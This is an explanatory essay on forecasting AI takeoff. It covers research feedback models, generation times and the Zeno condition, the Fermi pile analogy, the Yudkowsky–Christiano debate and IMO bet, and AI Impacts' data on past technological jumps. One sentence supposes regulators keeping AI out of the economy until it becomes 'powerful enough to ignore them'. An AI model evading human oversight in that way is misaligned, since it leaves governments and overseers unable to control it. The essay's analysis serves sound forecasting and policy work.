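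The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has focused more on the order in which AI learns the parts of a researcher's job. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. Between these points, AI also has to learn research taste, the skill that was hardest to explain in *AI 2027*. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding.

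The revision shows how much a forecast can change when the trigger stays the same but its early effects turn out weaker than expected. It gives little information about how long the takeoff itself would last.

### More researchers than anyone can use

In Jones's equation, a developer can make technology advance at any speed by adding enough researchers. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible even if researchers often get in each other's way. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over.

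Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research labour people or AIs can use at once. The limit rises as they develop better ways to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. He calls these methods "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents as an example. If AI research produces more AI researchers than such a team can coordinate, the extra ones mostly repeat others' work.

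The outcome then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research might make AI progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion in his model if other inputs stayed fixed, but an r above 1 would no longer guarantee one.

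Trammell expects AIs that do research to be easier to coordinate than human researchers in some ways. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experimental records. Moving from human to AI research might therefore cause one large increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of the same AI tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to eventually make teams of AIs more varied than human teams.

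Nobody knows how fast the limit would rise. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before adding agents stops helping. Experimenters could also improve the tools that coordinate the agents to see how easily that point moves.

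Even perfect coordination wouldn't let researchers do everything at the same time. With enough chips they can run many experiments at once, but within each experiment some calculations have to wait for the results of others, and more chips don't make those steps go faster. This is a problem for any model in which improvements take effect immediately, and Ord has worked out what happens to an intelligence explosion when there is a delay.

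### Why infinity needs shorter and shorter rounds

Before considering delays, Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to be singular, that is, to reach infinity at a finite date. Such growth is always singular in the equation above only because the equation raises A to a fixed power. A more general rule is dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of progress at level A. A tiny gain dA then takes time dA/f(A). The sum of these times from today's level to infinity may be finite or infinite, and growth is singular only if it is finite.

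The total is finite if f(A) is A^1.2, as in the example with β at 0.4, but infinite if f(A) is A·log(A), even though growth is still faster than exponential. The second case could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the number grew, by benefiting from the others' work. Few rules of this kind lie between exponential and singular growth, and Ord says this possibility would be little more than an interesting footnote if improvements took effect immediately.

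AI improves in rounds. A developer has to design a change, make it, perhaps train a new model, and only then use the result for further research. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second long, because each increase has to travel back to the microphone before it can cause another. A mathematical model of the feedback can ignore a delay that short, but a round of AI improvement can take months, which is too long to ignore.

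Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. His argument about it goes as follows:

1. Each round starts from a finite level of A and adds a finite amount, however large.
2. After any finite number of rounds, A is therefore still finite.
3. To reach infinity by some date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before that date.
4. This is impossible if rounds have a minimum length. If none can take less than a month, there can be at most twelve in a year.
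5. So generation times have to shrink towards zero, and do so quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.

Rounds that shrink towards zero don't necessarily meet the last condition. Rounds of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2 years. Rounds of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the ancient Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about doing infinitely many things in a finite time.

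A also has to grow without limit over those rounds. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if it meets both conditions. Even extraordinary gains in each round can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If the rounds shrink fast enough, growth is singular even if A gains only the same small amount each time.

The default is therefore growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. It happens whenever the gain from each round grows more than proportionally to A and the generation time has a minimum. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Some rounds are already extremely short, such as when an AI redesigns the software that gives it tools and instructions, but this is only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Pretraining a new model takes months, and inventing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. Eth and Davidson considered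 AIs that keep shortening the training of their successors, but didn't claim this could go on forever.

Confusing generation time, the interval between rounds of improvement, with doubling time can hide the result. Suppose an AI improves its efficiency once a month, by a factor of 2 the first time, then 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After five months it would be about two billion times as efficient, and during the fifth month its efficiency would take less than two days, on average, to double. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would fall towards zero, but efficiency would never become infinite because the AI would still improve only once a month.

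The example with r at 1.5 also changes. In the original model, efficiency becomes infinite after about 23 months. If improvements instead take effect only at the end of each month, so that the speed of research during a month depends on the AI available at its start, efficiency never becomes infinite. It still rises more than 3,000-fold after 23 months and several million-fold after 30.

### From human speed to machine speed

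The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple explosion in 1985 that does pass Ord's test. In his scenario, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after that. The times add up to four years, by the end of which computers have become infinitely fast. The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out that speeds need not keep doubling. It would be enough for the second, third and fourth generations to be 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, and so on, but 2, 3 and 4 times would be too slow.

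In practice, it takes time to design and manufacture a new generation of chips. Suppose a doubling can never take less than three months. The first four doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one also takes 3. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed grows 16-fold each year until something else limits it.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through similar phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at a speed set by human researchers. As AI does more of the research, the time between generations falls from a human timescale towards a machine one, and growth is faster than exponential. Once that time nears its minimum, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, if each generation still improves AI by about the same percentage. Finally, AI approaches some limit and progress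 levels off.

An intelligence explosion could stop far short of perfect intelligence. Ord lists several possible causes, including a lack of suitable training data, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, and flaws in the AI that started the process. One explosion might therefore end with a much less capable AI than another.

Only the second of these phases has the accelerating shape that people usually associate with an intelligence explosion, and it might not last long. But Ord's sequence depends on each round bringing a roughly constant percentage gain. If the gains grew from round to round, growth could stay faster than exponential even after generation times stopped falling.

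### What happens to the jump

In these models, a takeoff needs no single event to start it. With λ again at 0.6, research speeds up gradually as AI labour is added to a human workforce. If AI supplies 1% as much research labour as people do, progress is about 0.6% faster. At 10% it is 6% faster, and at 100% it is 52% faster. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, research goes a little over four times as fast.

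This partly answers the critics' question about timing. The loop from AI to better AI exists throughout, but at first human researchers do so much of the work that the loop hardly affects overall progress. It begins to have a substantial effect as AI's contribution becomes comparable to theirs. This doesn't require a special threshold or a reason for AI to start improving itself on one particular day.

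But the acceleration is unbroken only if AI labour builds up gradually. If AI remains unable to do some essential part of research until one new model can do all of it, the developer could quickly replace 20,000 human researchers with 100 million AI ones. With λ at 0.6, the pace of research would then rise about 166-fold. Progress would break sharply with the past even if the new model were only slightly better than the one before. Takeoff models that predict an unbroken acceleration therefore still depend heavily on Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI could already do most of the job, even if only implicitly.

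Without singular growth, there is also no date at which ability becomes infinite, and the mathematics doesn't require growth to continue until it reaches the physical limits of intelligence. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how many rounds of improvement there will be, how much each will add and what will stop them.

Ord points out that a constant speedup could be dangerous even if the curve of progress kept its old shape. If AI made research ten times as fast, one year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace, and a rival six months behind would be missing what used to be five years of progress. Each new model could also be a much bigger step up from the last, which would leave people fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems.

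Companies should at least be able to see such an acceleration happening in their own research. Well before AI has replaced all of their researchers, they can measure how long each round of improvement takes and how much of the research AI does. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. If those times fell quickly from one model to the next, governments would have a warning. They could not expect one in Byrnes's scenario, where the important work looks irrelevant until it is almost finished.

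## Whether a forecast of a jump must name its cause

Forecasters who expect a jump when somebody finds a missing idea usually can't say what to measure beforehand, unlike those who expect AI to speed up its own development gradually. Critics treat this as a reason for doubt. Some mean only that a scenario that names no cause is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the jump would come when it does. This criticism is hard to dispute, and it applies to several of the best-known scenarios.

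Others go further and argue that a jump with no named trigger should have a probability no higher than the base rate, which is the share of comparable technologies that have jumped. If one in twenty had jumped, the probability for AI would be at most 5%.

People often have good evidence that something will happen without knowing what will cause it. An insurer can predict that 19-year-old drivers will crash more often than 50-year-old drivers without knowing how any particular crash will happen. Similarly, there might be evidence that AI is more likely to jump than most technologies, even if nobody can describe how. The evidence usually offered is the leap from apes to humans.

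A critic who wants to limit the forecast to the base rate would also have to show that no such evidence sets AI apart. AI Impacts took this approach when it examined eleven reasons to expect a jump and looked for the weakness in each.

Naming a trigger can also make a forecast seem more likely than it is, because a detailed story is easier to picture. A jump caused by Sable's parallel scaling can't be more probable than a jump from any cause at all. A named trigger should raise the probability of a jump only if there is some reason to think the trigger is real.

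### Whether gradualists owe an explanation too

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky demands an explanation from the gradualists in turn. He thinks their principle that a slightly worse system comes first is too easy to satisfy. Whatever happens, someone will be able to look back and find earlier systems that pointed to the final one, and he expects GPT-3 to be a very good candidate. But such precursors may have little effect when they appear. For example, there was no news story in September 2000 a tenth as big as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even if a smaller attack had come first, the world's responses to the two would have been wildly disproportionate.

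He is right that the mere existence of a precursor rules out very little, but Christiano's claim is narrower. Christiano says that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, then a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and the explosion would have started with that one. This could be false, since the earlier system might not have been able to do it at all.

Yudkowsky's other reply is that gradualism is itself "asking for a specific miracle". For world output to double over four years before the most extreme growth begins, he argues, somebody has to build an AI that is general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to build much better AI. Companies and regulators have to let it into the economy quickly. Researchers then have to go four years without finding anything that generalises more deeply. Yudkowsky complains that gradualists never describe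 such an AI or say what would keep AI at that level for so long.

He also thinks they assume that the path to AGI will contain no secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could discover but few have. If there were a secret, one company could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky accepts that this is unlikely in some industries, such as chipmaking, where many firms compete over small improvements. But he thinks major inventions more often come from outside the main effort, as with the Wright brothers, whose spending was a tiny part of what the world was spending on ways to travel.

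Christiano replied that if strange prototypes can go straight from useless to world-changing, some should also go straight from useless to very profitable. He would be surprised if a research project produced something worth far more than it cost, at least in a field with many competitors. Yudkowsky answered that regulation and inertia would keep most such prototypes from making money.

Someone who expects AI's abilities to depart sharply from their recent trend has a greater burden of proof than someone who expects them to stay near it, because the trend is itself evidence for the second forecast. Yudkowsky objects that one could just as easily write an essay that takes a fast takeoff as the default and picks holes in every argument for a slow one. One could, but that default would have less support, because AI has a record of progress to extrapolate and no record of takeoffs.

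Christiano and Yudkowsky have much closer to an equal burden of proof when the forecast is about world output. Growth of 19% a year would be a drastic break with the present, so Christiano needs an argument for it as much as Yudkowsky needs one for a sudden catastrophe. Yudkowsky's forecast about output could even be right without any jump in AI ability, if regulators kept AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough to ignore them.

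Christiano himself said that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. He also said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if a field that had spent only $100 billion on research in its whole history then spent $1 trillion in a single year. Neither trigger requires a discovery, and outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing either one.

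### A threshold that physicists knew in advance

The standard example of a well-understood trigger is the first nuclear pile, which Yudkowsky describes at the start of his 2013 paper. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built it from uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Adding uranium raised k because each neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before escaping the pile.

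Suppose a source feeds one neutron into the pile in every round of splitting. If k is 0.999, the number of neutrons levels off near 1,000, but if k is 1.001, it keeps growing. After 1,000 rounds the two piles are still fairly similar, with about 630 neutrons in one and 1,700 in the other. After 10,000 rounds, the first has about 1,000 and the second about 22 million. So Yudkowsky is right that values of k just below and just above 1 lead to very different results, but the difference takes many rounds to appear. How sudden it seems depends on how long a round lasts.

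Fermi had calculated that the pile would become able to sustain a reaction between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. When his team added layer 57, they put in rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to keep the reaction from sustaining itself. On 2 December 1942 they drew one rod out a little at a time. After each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. The level doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

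Anyone who had seen only the graph of the neutron level would have expected it to level off again. Fermi had a good reason to predict a break in the pattern, and he used the same reasoning to predict where it would come.

He also had to know how fast the reaction would grow. The pile's k was 1.0006, but about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further decay of the split atoms. Without those, k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than the late neutrons allowed. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI can use some improvements almost immediately, such as better software, while others have to wait for a new chip factory.

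Yudkowsky points out that if Fermi had relied on the graph, or piled on bricks to see what would happen, the result would have been dangerous for students in Chicago. The threshold existed whether or not anyone had calculated it. Not knowing what would trigger a jump should therefore make us less sure that one will come, but it doesn't justify confidence that none will.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium, and he says nobody should expect "Fermi-style verdicts" about when AI will cross its threshold, because nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He hopes only for rougher answers, such as whether AI that tries to improve itself would ever pass the threshold. That is a reasonable hope, but in settling for it he concedes much of what the critics say about timing.

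### What could play the part of k

To match Fermi's prediction, a takeoff argument would need a quantity that people can measure beforehand, a value at which its behaviour changes, and some idea of how fast things would move after that. The closest candidate is r, the returns to research. In the simplest models, progress speeds up if r is above 1, and forecasters have estimated r from past research. But those estimates are based on research by humans, and an r above 1 does not start a takeoff until AI does much of the research itself.

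The arguments for a sharper break provide less that can be measured. A company could in principle observe Bostrom's crossover, the point where AI supplies most of the effort of improving itself, but progress needn't change much at that point. Byrnes estimates how much work and computing power his new learning method would need once researchers are on the right track, but he has no measure of how close they are to finding it. Yudkowsky gives no number for deep generality.

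Christiano suggested watching for when AI's output becomes comparable to people's, and estimating from there how soon takeoff would come. To track progress, he proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls.

Yudkowsky said this would be nice to measure but might not be relevant to anything important. He doubted that anyone could measure real AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. If he is right, the same problem affects his own k, which compares the size of one improvement in AI with the size of the next. Without a unit of improvement, nobody could tell whether k was 0.9 or 1.1 until the consequences were obvious.

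A good measurement can give warning of a jump even without a full theory. In the pile with a steady source, the neutrons level off at about 10 if k is 0.9, at 100 if k is 0.99 and at 1,000 if k is 0.999. An observer could have seen from these rising levels that the pile was approaching some kind of change, even though it settled each time. A company could look in its own AI research for the equivalent, which would be successive improvements leading to longer and longer runs of further improvements before people had to step in.

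### Adding up several unlikely triggers

A forecaster might think that each proposed trigger is unlikely but that a jump is still fairly probable, because there are several triggers. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of causing a jump. The chance that none of them does is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance that at least one does.

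This is a legitimate way to reason, and it shows why refuting one scenario only slightly weakens the general forecast. But the result depends on the 5% figures, which are easy to set too high. At 1% each, the five triggers together give less than 5%. Each figure also has to cover the whole path from cause to jump. Suppose each trigger has a 5% chance of existing, but half the time a weaker version would come first and spread the change over years. Then each trigger has only a 2.5% chance of causing a jump, and the total falls to about 12%.

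The triggers are probably not independent either. Several of them depend on the same underlying fact, such as whether a fairly simple method of general thinking exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it does. If it does, each trigger has a 50% chance of working; otherwise, none of them can work. Each trigger still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 10%. If the triggers always worked or failed together, that chance would be 5%.

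Double counting has a similar effect. Bostrom's missing insight, Yudkowsky's deep generality and Byrnes's learning algorithm could easily be three descriptions of one discovery. Spare computing power mostly amplifies a jump, so it shouldn't have a separate entry unless it could start one by itself. If such overlaps cut the list from five causes to three, the total is about 14%.

A forecaster who starts from a base rate and adds the probabilities of specific triggers risks counting the same causes twice. Past jumps had causes that people often failed to foresee, so the base rate already makes some allowance for causes that nobody has named. With a base rate of 10%, the total is about 30% if the five triggers are entirely additional to it. If they are the same kinds of cause that produced the earlier jumps, the forecast should stay at 10% unless there is a reason to think they are more common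 in AI. The base rate is also the best answer to the claim that unknown triggers deserve no weight, since any rate above zero already gives them some.

Christiano's 2018 essay considered the related argument that many individually weak reasons for a fast takeoff might be convincing together. He replied that each reason fits continuous change just as well. If he is right, adding more such reasons doesn't make a jump more likely. But if each reason were even one and a half times as likely on the sudden view, and the reasons were independent, five of them would raise the probability of a jump from 10% to about 46%. So the disagreement is about whether each reason favours a jump even slightly.

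### What the two sides could bet on

Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on almost anything, so that neither could claim afterwards that events had proved him right. They found it surprisingly hard to agree on a subject. Christiano expected the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. He would consider betting on "literally anything else" but Christiano's curve, but Christiano couldn't easily accept that bet. Yudkowsky also worried that competition might keep a company's income low even if its product had become much more useful.

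They did find one dated forecast they disagreed on, about how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their forecasts from November 2021. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

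AI reached gold in the last of those years. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, which the contest's graders certified. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that one of the company's experimental models had also reached gold-medal level, without tools or internet access. According to a comment on Christiano's post, he confirmed that the forecast had resolved in favour of gold.

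Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is weak evidence about his other beliefs. He had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so it should double the odds in his favour. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable would now give Yudkowsky odds of 2 to 1, and four such results in a row would raise them to 16 to 1. Even doubling the odds overstates the evidence, since both men had spent little time on their forecasts. Christiano originally wrote that Yudkowsky should get twice his own weight as a forecaster if AI won gold, but that Christiano should get only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if it didn't. He later withdrew this as a recommendation.

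He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on the smooth growth of machine learning. But he thought it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had been working on automated proofs and there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate.

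The previous year's result makes AI's gold even harder to read as support for a jump. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, the silver-medal standard. They took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language and solved one more problem. That is fast progress, and faster than Christiano expected in 2021, but gold came a year after a silver-standard result.

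Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 contest was also unusually lopsided. A coach of the American team, who rates Olympiad problems for difficulty, gave the five problems that the models solved ratings from 5 to 25, and the one they failed to solve a 50. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest. Epoch AI concluded that the new models had mainly shown greater reliability, by getting five complete proofs right with a single submission.

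A bet on economic growth would bear more directly on takeoff. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered 25% on four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045, as long as both men agreed that automation was responsible. Growth of 10% a year would raise output by about 46% over the four years, well short of the doubling in his own test. It was hard to decide when Yudkowsky would win, because his view allows the economy to look ordinary until very near the end. Christiano suggested paying him once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to fit in, but admitted that this was unsatisfying. Because the trigger in Yudkowsky's forecast gives no earlier sign, he could be right about the jump and still have almost no way to show it while the information was useful.

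## What past technologies and human origins show

A forecaster who can't identify what would cause a sudden jump in AI progress can still use how often other technologies have jumped as a starting point. People who expect a sudden takeoff usually put more weight on human evolution, because it produced the only known general intelligence.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The largest collection of historical cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It covers 38 trends, including the heights of the tallest structures and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. It collected these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google's images for abrupt graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress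 investigation*. It then chose measures related to some of the suggestions, depending largely on what data it could find.

For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been rising, usually by treating past progress as a straight line or an exponential curve. They calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. A gain equal to 100 years of progress that arrived five years after the previous record counted as a 95-year jump. If a measure stalled for a century and then rose just enough to return to its earlier trend, the rise didn't count as a jump.

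They called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that ten events had caused jumps that were both:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
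- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

Five more events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 appeared to cause jumps of at least ten years, but in trends so noisy or sparse that a surprising record was weak evidence of a real jump.

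The base rate depends on what is counted. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump, but some of those trends cover thousands of years. Only 1.4% of new records were large robust jumps, and the average trend had about one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance that a trend has one in any given decade is about 1%. The rate for modern technologies may be higher, because most of the jumps came after 1800, though better historical data could explain part of that.

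Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". AI Impacts hadn't finished this count when it rejected the eleven reasons to expect a jump near AGI, repeatedly arguing that jumps were rare. Those arguments are therefore somewhat weaker than they looked, at least on the question of whether a technology ever jumps.

### Whether anyone could have named the cause

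Nuclear weapons caused the most famous of the ten jumps. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

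Early nuclear bombs were not obviously a cheaper way to cause an explosion. In 2014 prices, AI Impacts estimates that an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, compared with about $10,500 for the TNT itself. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the figure to about $111,000 per ton. This evidence is weak, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. But it suggests that a technology can jump by thousands of years of progress on one measure and make no clear progress on another that people care about at least as much.

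Two facts about physics explain the jump in explosive power. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that materials typically store about a hundred thousand times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy per unit of weight. That alone needn't have caused a jump, because the first nuclear weapons could have used the energy very inefficiently. The first jet-propelled cars to beat cars with ordinary engines, for instance, were only a little faster. But a nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material, so Grace argues that feeble nuclear weapons weren't possible. A commenter replied that engineers can make very small nuclear weapons, and that poor-quality plutonium gives a weak explosion. Even small nuclear weapons seem to be far more powerful than TNT for their weight, but the exchange didn't settle whether a weak one would have been easier to build first.

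Hardly anyone could have named this cause in 1930. Physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, so experts had about six years' warning. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that before then nobody had considered investing in them and decided against it. As with the nuclear pile, once experts understood the physics, they had good reason to expect a break that they couldn't have predicted from the trend in explosives.

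The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was easier to foresee. The record speed for sending a weapon across the Atlantic had been 288 knots, by aeroplane, and the missile travelled at roughly 10,000, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it has to be moving at about 7,000 knots to get that far. Rockets had been improving faster than aeroplanes. Grace thinks anyone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted that the record would jump once rockets could fly that far.

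The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, had a similar cause. It was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner, which made it a 351-year jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

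AI research could jump in this way if an AI that already worked much faster than people gradually became reliable enough to finish long projects by itself. A forecaster could name this trigger in advance and measure how close AI was to reaching it.

Superconductors are the best example of a jump whose cause nobody could have named in advance. They carry electricity without resistance, but the early ones worked only at a few kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Physicists took the accepted theory, published in 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and the next year a related material did so at more than 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. A forecaster in 1985 would have had only a low base rate of such jumps to go on, and no particular reason to expect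 one in superconductivity rather than in another field.

### Which curve to extend

The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, shows how much the choice of curve affects the measured size of a jump. AI Impacts didn't have a full record of the largest ships, so it compared her with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. If their size was growing exponentially, she was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But their growth fits a hyperbola better, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, she was only 11 to 13 years early.

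This matters for AI because some models of an intelligence explosion produce the same kind of curve. A forecaster who extended AI's past progress exponentially would see a huge jump where those models predict none. However, the ship-size curve, which rose toward infinity, was a poor guide to what came next. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

Other trends changed speed without much of a jump. After the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record rose by 164 miles an hour each year instead of 1.8, yet AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the long-run rate. But Grace noticed sharp changes of pace in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress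 afterwards, so developers might not have years to absorb it.

### What the collection can and can't say about AI

AI Impacts set out to find jumps, so the 32% figure is at best a loose upper limit on how often technologies in general have them. It may also have missed some jumps, because it examined some trends for only part of their history.

Choosing a measure is a harder problem, since anyone can find a jump by making the measure narrow enough. AI Impacts excluded measures constructed to contain a jump and those far from anybody's concerns, but it still had to make many judgements. It also sorted the measures by what they describe. "Features" are useful qualities that aren't the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship, while "performance" is close to that purpose. The counts below include large jumps that weren't robust.

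| Kind of measure | Example | Trends examined | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of a ship | 16 | 11 |
| Basic physical feature | Brightness of a light source | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0 |
| Other | Number of books produced | 8 | 1 |

This gives some support to Christiano's claim that progress is smoother where people are trying hard to improve something. AI Impacts offers the same explanation for nuclear weapons. People care a great deal about the cost of destroying a target and somewhat less about the weight of the explosive, so they may already have found most of the small savings in cost. But six trends are a very small sample, and someone had to decide which measures counted as performance. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years either, though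 the image recognition data covered only the two years before the advance.

The method needs at least two earlier records, so it excludes measures that start from zero. This leaves out many of the cases people have in mind when they argue that the first example of a new technology is more likely to jump than the hundredth. The first example may work on a different principle from what came before, and that principle may be far better from the start, while a mature product is only slightly better than its previous version.

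The ten large jumps give this argument some support. The first telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight, the first nuclear weapon and the first intercontinental missile were all new kinds of technology that could be compared with older ones on the same measure. The Pyramid of Djoser was the earliest colossal stone structure in Egypt. But nobody has counted how many new kinds of technology produced no jump, so we can't say that first inventions produce jumps more often. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had a fairly effective, though much more unpleasant, drug.

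Whether AGI would resemble these firsts depends on how developers build it. If it comes from better versions of today's models, it will have a long line of useful predecessors, and the aeroplanes of 1919 are a good comparison. AGI might still cause a jump by crossing some threshold, but people could track its approach. If it comes from a method like the one Byrnes expects, which does nothing useful until it is nearly complete, it would be more like a nuclear weapon. By late 2026, AI was already doing valuable work in programming and research, so the comparison with aeroplanes is more natural unless a new method replaces the current one.

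### From chimpanzees to nuclear power stations

The argument from human origins starts with a jump much larger than any in the AI Impacts collection:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted only a few million years ago, which is a short time in evolution.
2. In that time, evolution could make only fairly small changes to the design of the brain, although it also made the brain a few times larger.
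3. Humans went on to master science and build nuclear power stations. Chimpanzees have done nothing like this, even badly.
4. So a small change to a brain much like a chimpanzee's can bring an enormous gain in ability.
5. AI developers might find a similar change and get a similar gain, without years of intermediate systems.

One version of the argument attributes most of the difference to brain size. If a brain a few times larger can do so much more, then an AI with a few times more computing power might as well. This gives the argument a clear trigger, but developers have already increased computing power by far more than that. For this version to predict a sudden takeoff, something must be special about an increase still to come.

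Christiano's reply concerns the third and fourth steps. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes his argument that evolution selected chimpanzees mainly for survival and reproduction, which had little to do with technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Because there was so little selection for these abilities, it would be unsurprising if some simple change could make a chimpanzee much better at them.

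Human technological ability might have risen suddenly when it began to matter for survival, without a comparable jump in what evolution had been selecting for all along. Similarly, a marathon runner who takes up cycling might soon beat experienced club riders. A graph of the runner's cycling ability would show a sudden rise, even though the fitness behind it had improved gradually for years.

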